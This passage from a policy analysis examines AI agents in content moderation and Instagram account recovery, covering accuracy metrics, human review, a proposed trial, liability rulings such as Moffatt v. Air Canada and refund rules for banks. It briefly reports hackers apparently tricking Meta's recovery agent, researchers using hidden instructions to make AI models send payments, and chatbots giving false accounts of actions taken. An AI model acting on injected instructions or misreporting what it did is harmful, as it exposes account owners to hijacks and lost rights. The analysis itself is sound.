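Human labels are not a very steady standard either. In one quarter, the measured share of Instagram views that included adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and in how their work was organised, which affected how they labelled the samples. Since a change in labelling raised one of Meta's measures by about half, a 13% difference seems unreliable unless the same people labelled both sides of the comparison. Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure how common violations are, and the more it does so, the more its figures will reflect agreement between AI systems.

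The two percentages are also ambiguous in a way that matters to account owners. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, for 400 errors in all. An AI system that catches 10% more violations finds 770 and misses 230. If it makes 13% fewer errors in total, it makes 348, so its wrongful removals come to

348 − 230 = 118

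Both of Meta's claims would then be true even though the AI removed 18% more harmless posts than people did. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, they fall from 100 to 87. Meta could resolve the ambiguity by publishing separate figures for the two kinds of error.

The average improvement of 13% can also hide large differences between areas. Meta says that in an early test on sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If one area improved that much, people may still be better in others. An insider quoted in the Financial Times report said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and other critics inside the company complained of poor performance measures. Meta rejects the criticism.

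Meta's published accuracy figures offer it some support. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figures at about 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. Wrong removals on Instagram therefore fell from nearly 13 in 100 to about 8 in 100. But Meta doesn't divide the figures between people and machines, and it calculates them for removed content, where a mistake loses the user a post. It gives no equivalent figures for bans.

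The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its test results and offered to assess the systems independently. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues argue in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that Meta needs independent oversight whether its staff or its AI systems do the moderating. That seems right, since Meta has never published a comparable test of its human reviewers either.

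### Why reversal rates can't answer the question

The DSA also makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These reports are useful for spotting changes, but a reversal rate is not an error rate. Tumblr's owner, for example, reversed or altered 42% of the decisions that users appealed in late 2025, but that figure leaves out decisions nobody appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all its decisions were wrong.

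Suppose a platform bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them by mistake. Half of the wrongly banned users appeal, as do 2% of the others, which makes 2,500 valid appeals and 1,900 invalid ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 57% of the appealed bans, although only 5% of all bans were wrong. A careless reviewer who restored only 250 wrongly banned accounts and no others would reverse under 6%, and the platform could present that low rate as proof of its accuracy.

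DSA reports must also include indicators of how accurate a platform's automated tools are. The law leaves much of the method to the platform, so the results are hard to compare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) noted that only Facebook, YouTube and Snap appeared to publish how common violations are, and that their exact methods were unclear. For appeals, the missing figure is how many refusals were wrong, which a platform can find out only by having someone re-examine a random sample of them.

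### People who check a machine's decision

Meta lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks it leaves to people. How much this protects users depends on whether the reviewer judges the case independently or just confirms the automated system's decision.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it, who then takes the blame for its errors. Before an agency uses a system, Green would require it to show by experiment that people can oversee the system effectively. If the same rule applied to Meta, the company would have to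 test whether its reviewers catch mistaken bans before relying on them to do so.

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they would have judged correctly without it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it by having 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

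| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If appeal reviewers were as suggestible as the radiologists, even very experienced ones would correct fewer than half of the mistaken bans when they could see the software's verdict. Moderation contractors with a few minutes for each case would probably do worse. The comparison is imperfect, because moderators do different work and rating a scan is harder than deciding many appeals.

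How a company organises the work can add to the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An appeals reviewer is in a similar position if upholding a ban takes one click and lifting it takes a written explanation. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

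Companies should not necessarily remove human reviewers. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people had been better than the AI and to hurt where the AI had been better. If appeals follow that pattern, human review should help most in cases that software handles badly, such as a ban for something a hijacker posted, and might make face matching worse.

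A platform can check for token review fairly easily. It can slip appeals with known answers into each reviewer's queue, including some where the software's verdict is wrong, and count how many of the wrong verdicts the reviewer corrects. Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the software's. A user, or a court like the one in Amsterdam that examined Uber's reviews, would learn far more from these measurements than from a statement that a person was involved.

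### When the person appealing is the impostor

When someone appeals a refused account recovery, the company still doesn't know whether that person owns the account. An owner and an impostor would both say that the system made a mistake.

Consider the invented platform with a million recovery requests again. Its lenient check lets 200 impostors through. If half of all the refused people appeal, reviewers receive 24,750 cases from owners and 4,900 from impostors. Suppose the reviewers are good, and approve 90% of the owners and only 5% of the impostors. They give 22,275 owners their accounts back, but they also approve

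4,900 × 0.05 = 245 impostors

The appeal would more than double the number of hijacks, even though each reviewer is right at least nine times in ten. To keep the additional hijacks to 20, reviewers could approve at most about 0.4% of impostors. To do that, they would probably need evidence the first check didn't have, such as an old device, a saved recovery code or confirmation from a trusted friend, rather than a more sympathetic reading of the same evidence. An impostor who loses an appeal also risks nothing by filing another, so the platform should require new evidence for the second attempt.

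Generated images weaken the selfie, one of the proofs of identity that owners are most likely to offer. Meta compares the selfie with photographs on the owner's Instagram profile, and if the profile is public, an impostor can use those photographs to make a fake. Google uses a private video, which gives an impostor less to copy. Both companies will have to keep improving their tests for a living person as the fakes improve.

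A live video call with a reviewer may not stop impostors. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the colleagues on screen were fakes. Prabhjyot Kaur, an analyst at Everest Group, told CSO Online that attackers try the easiest method first and turn to cloned voices or faked video only if it fails. As companies block the easier methods, they should expect more appeals that use faked video.

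Ban appeals are safer to decide when nobody disputes who owns the account, because a wrong reversal only lets a rule-breaker back onto the platform. After a suspected hijack, the reviewer has to establish who owns the account before lifting the ban, or the hijacker may get a working account.

### A trial that could settle it

No platform appears to have published a fair comparison of people and AI agents on account recovery or appeals. Ordinary records can't replace one because staff usually receive the cases that software couldn't resolve, so their raw error rate would look worse even if they made better decisions.

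A platform could run a randomised trial roughly like this:

1. It selects recovery requests and appeals before anyone has decided them, and adds test accounts whose true owners the researchers know.
2. It assigns each account at random to a trained employee, to an AI agent, or to an employee who sees the agent's recommendation. All three get the same evidence and the same rules.
3. It records the decision, the reasons and the time taken, but delays any change of ownership.
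4. Investigators who don't know the decision establish who owns the account, using stronger evidence such as old devices, saved codes or an identity check in person.
5. An outside body publishes the hijack and lockout rates for each group, with separate figures for easy and difficult cases.

Step 2 has to assign groups by account, not by request. Otherwise, an impostor could keep making requests until one reached the weakest group.

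The trial would need to be large, because impostors are rare. Suppose one group approves 2% of impostors and another 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 impostors

Impostors make up about one in six appeals on the invented platform, so each group needs roughly 14,000 appeals. Filling three groups would take about six weeks. If researchers supplied all the impostors themselves, as the Princeton team did, they would need about 6,900 test requests.

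Step 4 is the hardest because some owners give up after a refusal and never answer the investigators. If the platform counted these owners as impostors, whichever group refused the most people would look the most accurate. The investigators should write to every contact point the account has ever had and report unresolved cases separately.

The trial also has to account for impostors who learn and share their methods, which is a particular danger with an AI agent. After the first round, the testers should be able to share what worked and try it again on all three groups.

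## Who answers for a wrong account change?

People and AI agents will both make some wrong account changes, and the resulting losses can fall on the account's owner, the platform, or the company that supplied the agent. No court appears to have ruled on an AI support agent that wrongly changed an account. The closest well-known ruling concerns an airline's chatbot that gave a customer bad advice about a ticket.

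### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied six days after the first purchase. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after the journey. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to a page about the policy.

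Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A customer making that claim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all five.

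Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) attributes this claim to the airline itself, but the words are Rivers's paraphrase. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

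Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. (The fares listed in the decision actually give C$670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

### From wrong advice to a wrong action

One small-claims ruling is weak support for a general rule. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that the ruling doesn't bind US courts, but also that the tribunal needed little new law. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, also sees it as a modest step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Other courts could therefore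 follow the reasoning without first deciding what an AI agent is.

The tribunal's main point applies easily to actions. If a company answers for what its chatbot tells customers, it should also answer for a reset link that its server sends. The rest of the ruling fits a hijack poorly, because negligent misrepresentation protects people who relied on a statement, and the owner of a hijacked account usually never spoke to the agent. Ana would have to argue ordinary negligence instead, by showing that the company owed her a duty to check who was asking and was careless in doing so. She would also have to put a monetary value on her loss, which is harder than calculating Moffatt's difference in fares because private messages have no market price.

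A lockout can be closer to Moffatt's case. If the agent tells Ana that it has filed her appeal when it hasn't, and she misses the deadline, she has relied on a false statement from the company. But Air Canada lost its contractual defence because it described its terms without giving the tribunal a copy, and Meta's lawyers would be very unlikely to repeat that mistake.

Two courts reached rather different results in 2026. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries in its search results that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users can check the sources and know AI can be wrong, but the court treated the summaries as the company's own statements. The publishers hadn't asked the AI anything, so their position is closer than Moffatt's to that of someone whose account was hijacked.

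In January, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a user whose AI app gave the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that the court refused to treat the AI as the company's agent or its promise as binding, and made the company liable only if it was at fault. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the law should instead treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. The disagreement matters when an AI agent promises to restore an account, but much less when an account is hijacked, because a company that sends reset links without a working check is probably at fault under either approach.

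### Refunds for stolen money, little for a stolen account

Banks have had much clearer rules for decades. Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of noticing loses at most $50 to unauthorised transfers. After that the limit is $500, unless the customer takes more than 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer shown on a bank statement. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

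In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer loses at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, which is roughly 2FA, the customer loses nothing unless they acted fraudulently. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 to customers who were tricked by scammers into sending a payment themselves, according to Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it*.

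These rights depend on the customer's report reaching the right department. Mondaq warns that a chatbot can reply politely to a customer who writes "That transfer was not mine" and never pass the report on. Spoken or written notice of a wrong transfer can start the bank's legal duty to investigate, but whether a chatbot message counts depends on its content and the bank's procedures. For a credit card billing error, the customer generally has to write to a designated address within 60 days. A customer who believes a chatbot's claim to have opened a dispute could easily miss that deadline.

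Social media users have no comparable right to a refund. Meta's terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the past year, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If that cap applied to the Instagram hijacks and all 20,225 people received $100, Meta would pay about $2 million.

These terms don't fully protect Meta, however. In January 2026, US judge William Orrick considered a lawsuit by Facebook users who had lost their accounts to hackers. He disagreed that the terms "definitively preclude" their claims, according to MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026). But he dismissed the claims for the time being because the users hadn't identified a promise in the terms that Meta had broken, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026)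 reports. Finding one may be difficult, since Instagram promised only to "try to keep our platform secure" in a 2024 version of its terms.

The users' new complaint relies partly on the ability to delete content "at any time", which a locked-out user can't do. Meta replied that this phrase isn't an unlimited guarantee, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

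Europeans have a better legal argument. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a hacked company must prove its security was appropriate. This helps the account owner because the company has the evidence, but she must still show that she suffered harm.

### What each rule rewards

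A rule about who pays also affects how strictly a company checks identity. On the invented platform with a million recovery requests, the lenient check leads to 200 hijacks and 49,500 lockouts, and the strict check leads to 20 hijacks and 148,500 lockouts. Suppose each hijack does $1,000 of harm and each lockout does $20.

| What the platform has to pay | Cost with the lenient check | Cost with the strict check |
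|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| $1,000 per hijack | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 per hijack and $20 per lockout | $1,190,000 | $2,990,000 |

A platform that pays for neither hijacks nor lockouts will probably choose whichever check is cheaper to run or keeps more people using the app. If it has to pay for hijacks, as a bank pays for unauthorised transfers, it will choose the strict check. In this example that is the wrong choice, because the strict check prevents $180,000 of harm from hijacks but adds $1.98 million of harm from lockouts. A platform that pays for both errors would choose the lenient check.

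The strict check is worthwhile only if a hijack does more than $11,000 of harm, which is quite plausible for a bank account. For most social media accounts, copying the banks' rule without a remedy for lockouts could leave many honest owners worse off.

Liability can also make other safeguards worth paying for. In the earlier example, a three-day hold on risky requests prevented 153 hijacks. If the platform owed $1,000 per hijack, the hold would save it $153,000. Without liability, the platform would get only complaints about the delay. But larger payments would tempt some people to stage their own hijacks. A modest fixed sum, together with free restoration of the account, would reduce that temptation.

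If only the supplier of the AI agent had to pay, the platform would have less reason to connect the agent to a working check. Meta blames the Instagram hijacks on faulty server code, which an outside supplier of the language model would not have controlled. The account owner also can't be expected to know who the supplier is. It therefore makes more sense for the owner to claim from the platform, which can then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier caused the error.

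### Records that would have explained the Instagram hijacks

Whoever is liable in principle, an owner can't win a claim without evidence. A log of the AI agent's actions would provide some. For a hijacked Instagram account it might have looked like this, with invented details:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | Request for a reset link at a new email address | Logged-out visitor |
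| 02:14:09 | Call to the reset tool with that address | AI agent |
| 02:14:10 | Comparison with the address on file: no result | Server |
| 02:14:10 | Reset link sent to the new address | Server |
| 02:16:31 | New password, then login from an unfamiliar device | Holder of the link |

The third row would have identified the fault. It appears only if the log must include a result for every check, because a list of completed actions would have looked normal. The owner would also have learned when the hijack happened, which Meta's notice didn't include. The hijacker could also read a log kept inside the account, so the company should keep a copy that users can't edit and show the full version only to someone who has proved they own the account.

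The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose the role of automation in bans, and the DSA requires this in some cases. Under a similar rule for password resets, companies would have to disclose which system approved a reset and why. After the Instagram hijacks, Meta would have had to explain what the model requested and why the server accepted it. That could have settled whether the hackers had tricked the model, as several outside experts believed.

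Companies could also name a person responsible for each system, as UK banks already must for their main areas of business. A company lawyer signed Meta's letter to Nebraska, which doesn't identify anyone in charge of the recovery tool. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote record only that "we" agreed to leave the products on. If Meta had named someone, regulators would have known whom to ask about testing before the launch, though this wouldn't have revealed the bug.

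One reason to publish hijack and lockout rates is that Meta's explanations of its figures vary. In June, Isaac and Tan report, it credited AI agents with the 30% rise in recovered accounts in the United States and Canada, although in December it had credited a wider set of changes. Separate rates for each recovery route would help show which explanation is right. They would also have shown a jump in hijacks through High Touch Support, but a quarterly report would have come too late to stop it. The FCC makes phone companies record fraudulent SIM changes. A similar rule for platforms would have to define a hijack, or Meta could choose whether to count every affected account or only the breached ones.

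Incident reports have already proved useful, since Meta wrote its letters to the attorneys general under state data breach laws. But the letters leave basic questions open, such as how many victims were in each country. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all the victims in the United States, which is unlikely. Meta counted 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, or about 20 per million residents. At that rate, the whole country would have fewer than 7,000. A standard form that asked for victims by country would have settled the question.

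Meta appears to have run Instagram's assistant itself, so a supplier contract would probably have shown little about that case. Contracts matter more when a company outsources its support, as in the dispute over what Clorox had hired Cognizant to do. EU law already requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to oblige the supplier to help after an incident and, for critical services, to include a right to audit. A contract for an AI support agent could also specify who runs the identity check, who keeps the log and who pays for each kind of failure.

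In June, Meta introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use to book appointments or complete transactions, according to Isaac and Tan. If that agent changed the wrong customer's details, whether the business could see Meta's logs and recover its costs would depend largely on the contract. Insurance might cover part of the loss, though the insurer would presumably want to see the logs too. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London has offered cover since May 2025 for claims by people harmed by a faulty AI product.

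### When the customer's own agent makes the change

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that large US banks had found unapproved AI agents in customers' accounts. An Axios reporter explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that many customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. Others use a data-sharing service. For example, Meta's personal agent Muse connects through Plaid to help users analyse their spending, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

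According to Journal de l'économie's *Des bots d'IA entrent dans les comptes bancaires des utilisateurs sans invitation* (2026), banks found that users' AI agents had contacted call centres without specific permission. A support agent could therefore receive a request from another AI agent that knows the customer's password and account history. Correct answers to questions about either would not prove that the customer wanted the change.

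It isn't clear how common this is. Morgan Stanley blocks such agents but told reporters it hadn't seen any rogue ones on its platforms, and Charles Schwab's chief executive said his company had to block "not many", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. None of these reports describes an agent that changed a password or a contact point.

TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that responsibility for an agent's mistakes is still unclear. Journal de l'économie is more definite, calling a refund highly unlikely because the customer gave the agent the login. US rules partly support this. If a customer gives a person their login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. But software isn't a person, and a court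 would have to decide whether the company behind it counts as one. The customer's case is stronger if a scammer used hidden instructions to take control of the agent. Callsign cites tests in which researchers manipulated four of 26 AI models into making payments that way.

The brokerage Robinhood limits losses in advance by giving its accounts for AI agents separate funds, spending limits and an emergency switch, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Many banks now give certain agents read-only access to account data, Mother Jones reports.

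A social media platform could also give agents a separate login that lets them read and post but not change contact details, and require the account owner's fingerprint or a security key for those changes. Without these limits, if Ana gives her assistant her Instagram password and access to her mailbox, it can pass every step of an email change, including entering the code sent to her old address. Akoya (2026), which sells banks a different way to share data, warns that agents with access to email or text messages may complete login checks this way.

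Separate logins would also make it easier to decide who should pay. If the platform let an agent exceed its limits, the platform should bear the loss. If Ana gave the agent her own password, she has a much weaker claim for compensation. She should still be able to get her old email address back, because restoring it costs the platform very little.
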